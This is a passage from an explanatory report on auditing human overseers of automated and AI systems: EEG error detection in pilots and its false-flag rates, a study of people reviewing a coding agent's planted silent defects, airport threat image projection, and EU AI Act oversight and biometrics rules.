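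That accuracy is much less impressive. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if the researchers used equal numbers of missed and heard alarms, and always guessing "heard" would be right 64% of the time if they didn't. But the design was cleaner in one respect, because the program used only EEG from before the alarm and so couldn't detect responses to the sound or the button press. This may explain the lower accuracy, but so may the different equipment and methods, or the fact that the volunteers were flying the aircraft themselves.

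### When errors are rare

Even if every flag reflected a real response to an error, the program would face another problem in everyday use, because half of the windows in the study contained an error, while almost none would in normal flying.

The reported recall of 83.3% and precision of 86.8% imply a false-positive rate of about 12.7%, assuming equal numbers of windows with and without errors. Given 1,000 of each, the program would correctly flag 833 windows with errors. Those 833 would be 86.8% of all its flags, so it would raise about 960 flags in total, and about 127 of them would be on error-free windows.

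Now suppose that a pilot makes one error every five minutes. Five minutes contain 300 one-second windows, 299 of them without an error:

false flags = 299 × 0.127 ≈ 38

precision = 0.833 / (0.833 + 38) ≈ 2%

The program would raise about 38 false flags for every error, or 7.6 a minute, and only about one flag in 50 would be right. With rarer errors, precision is lower still:

| How often errors occur | False flags per error | Share of flags that are correct |
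|---|---|---|
| In half of all windows, as in the study | 0.13 | 86.8% |
| Once a minute | 7.5 | 10% |
| Once every five minutes | 38 | 2% |
| Once an hour | 456 | 0.2% |

The estimate is approximate because the reported figures are not fully consistent. A recall of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 12.7% imply an accuracy of 85.3%, but McGuire and Moshfeghi report 86.8%. They may have averaged each measure separately, or the two classes may not have been equal in size. If the reported accuracy is correct and the false-positive rate is not, that rate would be 9.7%, giving 29 false flags per error and a precision of about 3%. The paper also describes the EEG windows as 512 samples at 256 samples a second, which is two seconds, not one. Two-second windows with the 12.7% false-positive rate would give about 19 false flags per error and a precision of about 4%.

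The program would work much worse for some pilots than for others. For one pilot, its accuracy was 72% and its F1 was 79%. With equal numbers of windows with and without errors, these scores are possible only if the program caught nearly every error and also flagged more than half of the error-free windows. In flight, this pilot would get a false flag about every two seconds.

### Ways to reduce false flags

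The simplest remedy is to flag a window only when the program is more certain, but the program then catches fewer errors. Suppose errors come every five minutes and a program catches half of them. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one error-free window in 600. McGuire and Moshfeghi report results for a single setting, so we can't tell whether their program could do this.

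Spüler and Niethammer's program was about 75% accurate when they gave it equal numbers of windows with and without errors and the exact time of each collision. It did much worse when they ran a version of it continuously over the whole recording, with a high threshold. That version left 96.1% of error-free seconds unflagged but caught only 8.7% of the seconds in which a collision had happened. With one error every five minutes, it would raise about 12 false flags per error, and less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

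Their experiment also included machine errors, in which the game moved the cursor in the wrong direction for two seconds. In the continuous test, the program caught 44.2% of the seconds containing these errors but also flagged about a quarter of the error-free seconds, or 15 a minute.

Another remedy is to combine several windows, for example by requiring two flags in a row. If false flags were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.127², or 1.6%. That would reduce the 38 false flags to about five, and precision would rise to about 13% if the program still caught 69% of errors (0.833²). But real windows aren't independent, because whatever caused one false flag, such as a conversation or turbulence, is likely to continue into the next second. A brain response that lasts only half a second may also appear in just one of the two windows.

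Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, used both remedies in a live test. Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target with hand movements, and in 30% of attempts the arm stopped unexpectedly. The program raised a flag only when two consecutive, heavily overlapping windows passed a threshold tuned to each person. It detected 70% of these failures. It also raised a false flag in 13.2% of the attempts without a failure. Those attempts lasted only about two seconds each, so this is roughly four false flags a minute. If a failure happened once every five minutes, about 3% of the program's flags would be correct.

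This experiment is more relevant to oversight than the flight study, because the machine failed and the person had to notice. The failure was easy to notice, though, since the arm stopped and lifted while the person was trying to move it.

An analyst could count the flags over an hour to estimate how many errors a pilot had made, rather than trying to identify each error. With McGuire and Moshfeghi's program, an hour without errors would produce about 456 flags. Twelve errors would raise the expected total by only eight or nine, but the total would typically vary by about 20 from hour to hour by chance alone. Changes in workload or in the fit of the EEG cap would add more variation.

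The most promising remedy is to run the program only when an error is likely, such as after an alarm. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, an EEG study of pilots in real flight, found that the brain's response 120 to 230 milliseconds after an alarm began was less consistent when pilots missed the alarm than when they detected it.

Checking for errors only when an alarm sounds removes most of the opportunities for false flags. Dehais and colleagues' volunteers missed 36% of alarms. At that rate, if a program detected missed alarms with the same recall and false-positive rate as McGuire and Moshfeghi's had for errors on the tablet, about 79% of its flags would be correct. Nobody has shown that a program can detect missed alarms that well. The best of Dehais and colleagues' predictions were right 66.9% of the time. If a program were that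 accurate for both missed and heard alarms, about 53% of its flags would be correct.

Even if a program checks the EEG only when a pilot could have just made an error, most of its flags can be false alarms if errors are rare at those moments. For example, it could check each time a pilot set a new altitude. If one setting in 100 was wrong, a program with a recall of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 12.7% would be correct in only about 6% of its flags.

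## Sensors tested on people supervising a coding agent

Unlike the pilots working on the tablet, who had no machine to oversee, participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues supervised an AI coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. The researchers recorded their gaze, heart activity, breathing and typing. The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Those who fixed a defect spent longer on the task and spent a smaller share of that time typing, but the researchers could not tell from heart and breathing measures which defects participants had fixed.

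### An agent with planted defects

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or ask the agent about it. Before handing in a task, they had to get the code to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing did not guarantee correct code.

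In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect that passed the checks in another, and failed the checks in the third, where a comment explained the problem. Participants couldn't hand in a task with a visible failure until the checks passed, but they could hand in one with a silent defect. The researchers varied the order of the three kinds of code from person to person. One of the 72 silent-defect tasks had no usable result, which leaves 71.

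A simple 95% uncertainty range for the 39% runs from about 29% to 51%. The true uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats the 71 cases as independent, but nearly every participant contributed two.

The result also depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the defect 9 of 12 times in a billing task, but only 1 of 12 times in a task about merging overlapping class times, where the agent's code also merged classes that ran back to back.

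More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Whether a test exposes this depends on what goes into it, as these invented amounts show:

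| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The test with the cancelled charge is relevant because the task includes cancellations, but the code handles them correctly. Only the test with the refund exposes the defect, and the participant must still realise that $50 is wrong. Participants could also find the defect by reading the code.

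Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage reached | All 71 cases | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
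| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed in total, including two by other routes | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they never produced evidence of it. In 23 of the 34, they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five, they looked into a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one. In the other six, they did no extra checking.

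In another five cases, they had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise what it meant, like many pilots who looked at a false mode annunciation. In the remaining four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

The 39% is therefore the share of defects that participants corrected. They caught at least 30 of the 71, or 42%. They may also have caught the two fixed by other routes, but someone who rewrites code can remove a defect without noticing it.

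These stages are partly a matter of judgment. The researchers inferred them from participants' messages to the agent, tests and edits, using video where the meaning was unclear. Two researchers independently coded a sample and agreed on 75% of it. A participant who read the code closely but said nothing would have left little evidence of doing so.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. When they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They did not check more often in the second round.

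Suspicion may explain part of this improvement. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is probably a better guide to how people check an agent they have no special reason to doubt. But another participant put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", so people might check more carefully when an error would matter.

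Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants "corrected" sound code. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't calculate d′ or tell whether the second round made people better at telling faulty code from sound code or just more suspicious.

### What participants said about their own checking

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases in which a silent defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 even on the class-times task, where 11 of 12 participants left the defect in place. In the first round, it was 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were similarly confident when judging correct and incorrect assertions, although they judged the incorrect ones much less accurately.

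Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they had fixed the defect.

But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding and repairing a defect may have raised their ratings by giving them good reason to think they had checked thoroughly. The ratings also can't be used to compare overseers, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend significantly more time or run significantly more tests than others.

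### Time, pauses and gaze

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time, because the participant has to change the code, or have the agent change it, and then test it again. Participants may also have spent longer checking the code, which could have helped them find the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues do not separate the time before participants recognised the defect from the time afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from checking.

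Participants also paused their typing much more when they fixed the defect. They were not typing for 62% of the time in those cases, compared with 43% when they didn't fix it. Assuming both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen case with a fix would have a larger share of pauses than a randomly chosen case without one about 82% of the time. One or two of the 21 keyboard and mouse measures examined might have differed by chance, but this difference was probably too large to be one of them.

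Multiplying the averages gives about 6.7 minutes without typing when participants fixed the defect and 2.5 when they didn't. They therefore seem to have spent most of the extra five minutes not typing. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking. They may also have been waiting while the agent made repairs.

Time on task would be a poor guide to how well someone had reviewed the agent's work, unless the auditor also knew how hard the task was. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most fixed the defect, and 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where almost nobody did.

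The results for gaze were inconsistent. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations when they fixed a defect than when they didn't (147 a minute compared with 167), and their eyes made fewer, shorter jumps. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they fixed the defect. In this group, the differences in how often and how far their eyes jumped were no longer statistically significant.

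This can happen if people who fix more defects also tend to have steadier eyes. The overall comparison then partly measures differences between people, but an auditor wants to know whether a given person caught a particular error.

These measures describe general eye movements. The paper does not report whether participants looked at the faulty lines of code, which would have been closer to what the cockpit studies measured. In those studies, not looking at a display was good evidence that someone had missed a problem, though looking at it did not prove they had caught it.

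### A warning that may wear off

The researchers expected a visible failure to make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. Overall, it made almost no difference. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

The timing may have mattered, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. (The overall percentages imply one more fix, probably in the group of 24, which would still leave a large difference.) Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert but a single success can undo the effect. This would fit the long-standing finding that people check less when automation seems to be working.

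The evidence is weak because the 11 cases came from only six people. The groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the difference in their results remained when the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. After the visible failure, participants eventually did much worse than the 39% they had achieved before it, whereas a loss of alertness alone should have returned them to about that level. Chance, or the particular six people, may explain part of the gap.

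### Why the heart measures showed nothing

The pulse sensor in participants' smart glasses was too noisy to use, so the researchers relied on a Garmin watch. None of the watch's heart or breathing measures reliably differed between silent defects that participants fixed and those they didn't. The measures showed participants calming down over the session, probably as they got used to the laboratory.

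The watch's measurements also did not reliably differ between correct code, silent defects and visible failures, even though the failed checks and the comment in the visible failures told participants that something was wrong. The watch's failure to distinguish fixed from missed silent defects is therefore only weak evidence that noticing an error has no effect on the body. But it does show that an auditor couldn't rely on this watch, used in this way.

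One likely reason is that the researchers averaged each measure over the whole task. Suppose a person's heart rate rises by 10 beats a minute for ten seconds when they notice a defect. Over a task lasting 10.8 minutes, or 648 seconds, the average would rise by very little:

10 × 10/648 ≈ 0.15 beats a minute

Standing up or talking could easily have a larger effect.

A finer analysis would compare the heart's response at the moment evidence of the defect appeared, between participants who recognised the defect and those who didn't. The computer would have recorded that moment, for example when a test gave a wrong total. But participants failed to recognise the evidence in only five cases, too few for a useful comparison.

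Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, also learned little from heart measures. Sixty students did one 20-minute Java task with ChatGPT and another without it. Heart rate variability and skin conductance, which the researchers recorded for 34 of the students, did not differ between the two conditions. But the ratio of theta to alpha rhythms in the EEG was lower with ChatGPT, which the researchers interpret as lower mental effort.

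That difference appeared in the first task but not the second, where students using ChatGPT blinked more instead. Both results are about how hard the students were working, not whether they noticed errors. AI use and task order usually explained less than a tenth of the variation in a measure. Most of the variation was between participants, so a fixed threshold for "paying attention" would suit some overseers and not others.

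*Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension* (Hijazi, Durães and colleagues, 2023) reports a more hopeful result. A program predicted the quality of people's code reviews with 87.77% accuracy, using heart rate variability, pupil size and gaze. But it also used the reviewer's expertise, the complexity of the code, the time spent and how often the reviewer returned to a passage. Expertise and time were also related to success in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and both can be recorded without body sensors. To find out what the sensors add, researchers would have to compare the program with a version that didn't use them.

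### Brain responses to bugs

Dissanayake and colleagues did not record EEG, so their experiment did not test whether the brain responds when a person notices an agent's mistake. Other researchers have recorded the brain activity of programmers reading faulty or confusing code, but not of programmers supervising an AI agent.

In *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*, Kuo and Prat (2024) showed programmers lines of Python one item at a time, which made it easy to align the EEG with each item. Code that broke the rules of the language produced a rise in voltage 500 to 800 milliseconds after the faulty item appeared. Valid code with an implausible meaning produced a dip at 300 to 500 milliseconds. The response to broken rules was stronger in more expert programmers.

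A silent defect probably wouldn't produce either response. Code that ignores refunds is valid Python, and each item in it can look reasonable. A reader would have to compare it with the billing rules to see the error. People also don't normally read code one item at a time.

Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, recorded EEG while 24 programmers read whole snippets of code at their own pace. Half of the snippets contained a confusing passage, such as misleading indentation, and the rest had a clear equivalent. When the researchers aligned the EEG to the moment the snippet appeared, they found no difference between the two kinds. When they used an eye tracker to align it to the reader's first look at that passage or its clear equivalent, they found that confusing code produced a larger positive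 response at the front of the head, about 390 to 660 milliseconds after that look.

The first analysis found nothing because readers took three to four seconds on average to reach the passage, and that delay varied by a similar amount. This is direct evidence that coarse timing can hide a real brain response, so a null result based on whole-task averages is even less surprising.

The snippets were confusing but not wrong, so the response did not come from catching an error. Readers correctly worked out what the confusing code would do 70% of the time, compared with 88% for clear code. An auditor who saw the response would not know whether the reader had understood the code.

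Castelhano, Duarte and colleagues (2018), in *The role of the insula in intuitive expert bug detection*, had professional programmers search C code for real bugs while an MRI scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The programmers selected a line as soon as they suspected a bug and pressed another button when they were sure, on average about ten seconds later. Part of the insula, a region deep inside the brain, was more active when they first suspected a bug than when they confirmed it. The number and length of their eye fixations, measured with an eye tracker, did not differ between these two moments.

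Castelhano, Duarte and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of 21 programmers in a later study, *Software Bug Detection Causes a Shift From Bottom-Up to Top-Down Effective Connectivity*, and again found activity in the insula when the programmers suspected a bug.

These studies provide the best evidence that suspecting a bug in code has a measurable effect on the brain. But the researchers needed button presses to find the effect, and a press already shows that the person suspects a bug. The 2018 study also found no difference in brain activity between correct suspicions and false ones.

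## Auditing overseers with planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the silent defects themselves, so they knew which ones their participants had missed. An organisation can test its own overseers the same way, without body sensors, by planting known errors in their ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

### How an audit would run

Imagine an insurer whose AI system summarises claims and whose staff approve each summary before anyone pays. An audit would have five steps:

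1. The auditor builds a library of errors by copying mistakes that the system has really made, such as a wrong date or a missing exclusion, into sound summaries.
2. Software plants these errors at random in a small share of the staff's normal work.
3. The software records whether the reviewer flags each summary, planted or not.
4. The software removes every planted error, caught or missed, before anyone acts on the summary. The reviewer then checks the original version.
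5. The auditor calculates the catch rate from the planted errors and the false-alarm rate from the sound summaries.

The first step is the hardest because an organisation mostly knows about the mistakes that somebody caught. A library built from those will contain too many easy errors. To find harder ones, the auditor could have an expert redo a random sample of approved summaries from scratch. The library also needs variety. The defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment varied so much in difficulty that an audit relying on a single one could have been badly misleading.

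Suppose the staff review 2,000 summaries, 60 of them with planted errors:

| | 60 summaries with planted errors | 1,940 other summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 97 (7 real errors, 90 false alarms) |
| Passed | 18 | 1,843 |

The catch rate is 42/60, or 70%. To get the false-alarm rate, someone has to examine the 97 other summaries the staff flagged. If seven contain real errors, the remaining 90 are false alarms, about 4.7% of the sound summaries.

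The auditor can also estimate how many real errors the staff missed. If the staff catch 70% of real errors too, and they caught seven, there were probably about ten, and they missed about three. Software testers call this method error seeding. It assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the staff catch only half of the real errors, there were about 14, and they missed about seven.

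### False weapons in X-ray images

Airports have run audits like this for over twenty years. Under a system called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If so, the screener checks the bag's image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

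The planted weapon exists only in the image, so nobody comes to harm if a screener misses it. An error planted in a prescription or a computer program could do damage if the auditing software failed to remove it. Planting errors in copies of finished cases may be safer for such work, provided overseers can't tell the copies from live cases.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted images. The software planted a threat in 2.9% of bag images, within the usual range of 1% to 4%. The average screener saw 345 planted threats in six months, which implies they inspected about 12,000 bags.

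To find out whether screeners' scores on planted images reflected their ability to find real weapons, the researchers compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, and those who did better on planted images also did better on covert tests. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance of finding it to about 85%.

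The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overestimated how many real weapons screeners would find. Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who scores 90% would detect 90% of real threats. They also cite an earlier study that found a moderate link between the two kinds of test in one data set and none in another.

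Planted images can also show when performance declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate on planted images began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. It fell by 2% at first and then more steeply as the shift went on.

### Problems at the checkpoint

Some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a representative sample of planted images. According to Buser and colleagues, the screeners thought about a third of the images had visible flaws and looked unrealistic. A screener can catch such an image by spotting the flaw rather than recognising the weapon.

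Screeners may also remember images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, showing each weapon from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The average hit rate rose over the four years and passed 90% towards the end. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had got used to the images.

The high scores also made it harder to tell screeners apart. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

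| Reliability | Planted images needed per screener, first six months | Planted images needed, last six months | Screeners who saw too few, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

By the end, the airport could not have met the strictest standard for a single screener, even though each inspected thousands of bags. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

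Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, similarly recommend pooling data and using a large library of representative threats. They also advise accounting for how hard each image is, which depends on factors such as the angle of the weapon and the clutter in the bag. Otherwise, a screener may get a low score just because the software gave them harder images.

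The system in Buser and colleagues' study did not provide a false-alarm rate either. It counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids, so the researchers couldn't calculate d′. Some airports use prepared images of whole bags, with and without weapons, so they can measure false alarms.

An audit also fails if nobody collects the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2016 that between 2009 and 2014 some airports had not reported data on how well screeners identified prohibited items, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required it. TSA also told GAO that it did not systematically look for national trends in the results. In October 2016, TSA issued new procedures for collecting and submitting the data on planted images, and later sent its regional offices monthly lists of airports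 with missing data, according to GAO.

### How many planted errors are enough

A perfect score can be less impressive than it looks. If an overseer misses a share *p* of errors, their chance of catching all of *n* planted errors is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An overseer who misses 5% of errors has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 planted errors. Catching all 60 therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For *n* planted errors with no misses, this limit is approximately 3/*n*.

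| To rule out a miss rate above | Planted errors needed, with no misses | Outputs to review if 3% contain planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 970 |
| 5% | 59 | about 1,970 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,970 |

An airport screener could reach the last row in six months, but many overseers of AI systems could not. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. At that minimum, a tutor would review 60 conversations over a 12-week term, and a 3% planting rate would put errors in about two of them. All eight tutors together would see about 14 planted errors, which is enough for a rough group average but not for judging any one tutor.

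Planting more errors would produce results sooner, but it would take up more of the overseers' time and make errors seem more common than they are. Planted errors could also benefit the overseers. The tutors were unsure whether their interventions made any difference, and learning that they had caught a planted error would at least show them that they could find mistakes.

### What a sensor could add

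If the overseer flags a planted error, the record already shows that they responded to it. A sensor is more useful for explaining why they did not flag one:

| What happened | What a sensor might show | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer never looked at the error | No fixation on it | More time, a clearer layout |
| They looked but did not recognise it | A fixation on it, but no brain response to an error | Training, something to compare the output with |
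| They recognised it but did not act | A fixation on it and a brain response to an error | More authority, clearer rules about what to report |

An eye tracker can often identify the first case. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 letter-like shapes for a T or an O. Each target appeared in only 10% of the displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 17.8% of the targets, which leaves about 14% that they looked at but didn't identify. Both kinds of miss were common, so an auditor who knew only the total miss rate might have chosen the wrong remedy.

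The method needs an error with a definite location. It also can't distinguish an overseer who failed to recognise an error from one who recognised it and let it pass. EEG might be able to distinguish them, but no experiment covered here has shown this for errors in an AI system's work.

It takes fewer resources to ask. The auditor can reveal a missed error straight after the review and ask whether the overseer had seen it. Some people will claim to have noticed an error when they hadn't, but the auditor could test such claims by asking what was wrong before pointing it out.

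### Correcting for an imperfect sensor

Suppose an auditor does use a sensor to estimate how many planted errors an overseer noticed. Here, the sensor's sensitivity is the share of noticed errors that it marks as noticed, and its specificity is the share of unnoticed errors that it leaves unmarked. If both are known, the auditor can correct the total for the sensor's mistakes:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

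For example, a sensor with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity marks 35 of 100 planted errors as noticed:

(0.35 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

This works because a sensor with these properties would correctly mark 20 of the 25 noticed errors and wrongly mark 15 of the 75 unnoticed ones, for a total of 35. But the correction applies only to the total, so the auditor still can't tell which 15 of the 35 marks are wrong.

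The correction also increases the uncertainty. The standard error of the flagged rate is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.60 gives a standard error of about 8 points for the corrected rate. If the overseer had reported each error they noticed and the auditor had counted 25 reports, the standard error would have been about 4 points. The audit with the sensor would need more than three times as many planted errors to be equally precise.

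A weak sensor makes the result meaningless. If sensitivity and specificity were both 52%, about as good as the heart signals in McGuire and Moshfeghi's flight study, the standard error with 100 planted errors would be about 125 percentage points.

These calculations assume that the auditor knows the sensor's exact sensitivity and specificity. To measure them, someone has to know which errors the overseer noticed, and the easiest evidence is the overseer's own response. The auditor could compare recordings of planted errors that the overseer flagged with recordings of ones they didn't flag. But the second group would include errors that the overseer noticed and let pass, which are the cases the sensor was supposed to find. The program might also learn to recognise signs that a person is about to press the button rather than signs that they have noticed an error.

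The sensor's accuracy can also drift. Suppose specificity falls from 80% to 70% without the auditor knowing. An overseer who notices 25% of errors would then produce about 42 or 43 marks per 100, and the formula would estimate that they notice 37.5%. To catch this, the auditor would have to keep recalibrating the sensor with fresh planted errors, so the sensor can't replace planted errors.

### Errors that nobody planted

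Nobody knows about real errors in advance, so an analyst has no known moment to align the sensor recording with, and searching the whole recording would produce mostly false flags. This undermines the hope that sensors would work on real errors.

Gaze recordings might still help explain why an overseer missed a serious error that comes to light months later. An investigator could check whether the person who approved the work had looked at the faulty passage, but only if the organisation had stored recordings of everyone's eye movements.

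For now, the best evidence about real errors comes from having a second person redo some of the work. The second person will miss some errors too, and may share the first person's blind spots. Redoing the work also takes a lot of effort if errors are rare, because finding ten errors that occur once in 1,000 outputs means rechecking about 10,000. An auditor who plants errors avoids this effort, but has to assume that the planted errors resemble real ones.

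### How an audit changes the overseer

Planted errors may make people check more carefully. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, students found 68.0% of the targets in ordinary displays when there were no planted ones, and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and revealed it afterwards. In particular, students were less likely to miss a target without ever looking directly at it.

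This improvement is welcome if the audit is permanent, but a temporary audit would overestimate how well people check after it ends. The effect may be smaller in real work, because the researchers added 50 planted displays to 150 ordinary ones, a far higher rate than airports use.

Planting targets seems to help because real ones are rare. Visual search experiments have repeatedly found that people, including professional screeners and radiologists, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This evidence is firmer than the mixed results on reliable automation, although looking for a known shape is simpler than judging an AI system's work. Planted targets make targets seem more common, and Becker and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that this, not the feedback, produced the benefit.

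The improvement did not extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When all the planted displays contained a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. When 20% of the planted displays contained the rarer target, students also became slightly better at finding it. An auditor who plants only wrong dates may therefore make overseers better at finding wrong dates but not other errors. It would be better to plant every known type of error at least occasionally, though auditors can't include types they haven't thought of.

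Overseers can also become too used to planted errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in planted images may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them nothing was planted. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects so that screeners continue to expect real threats. Someone checking an AI system's work could similarly assume that a suspicious passage is probably planted and not pursue it.

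Rewards and penalties give people a reason to improve their scores without getting better at the job. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise them for their results. An overseer who wants a good score can flag anything doubtful, tell colleagues which errors are planted, or learn the auditor's habits. Counting false alarms discourages excessive flagging, and regularly replacing the planted errors makes the other two tactics harder.

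Overseers could also learn to game a body sensor, much as the drivers in Mueller and Gershon's study learned to silence their car's alerts. If a company rewarded overseers for looking at every paragraph, many would probably learn to move their eyes over the text at the right speed. A brain response is harder to fake, but people might still try to produce whatever the program rewards. The catch rate is harder to fake than a gaze pattern, because an overseer can't flag planted errors selectively without some way of recognising them.

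### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

The article does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure catch rates. An organisation could use planted errors to show that its oversight works, but it could instead try to comply through training and a well-designed interface. Developers also don't yet have an official technical standard for oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the high-risk rules and have so far published only one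 standard, on quality management.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. Under the 2026 amendments, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain systems in hiring, education and policing. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk.

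### What EU law restricts

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret to include heartbeats, EEG, eye tracking and typing patterns. An ordinary audit with planted errors falls outside the ban because it only needs to record which outputs the overseer flagged.

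The legality of a sensor that detects noticing is less clear. Recognising an error isn't obviously an emotion, but the Act lists surprise as an example of one, and Stites and colleagues interpreted one of the brain responses to a machine's errors as surprise. The European Commission allows systems that detect fatigue in pilots or drivers, because it counts fatigue as a physical state. It also allows eye tracking that only records where students look during an online exam. But it considers emotion recognition illegal when a school uses it to infer students' attention, or when an employer uses it to measure boredom without a safety reason.

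An eye tracker that shows whether an overseer looked at a passage would therefore probably be allowed, while a program that infers attention or surprise from EEG might not be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the boundary between emotions and physical states is thin, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers moods and intentions. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide what the ban covers.

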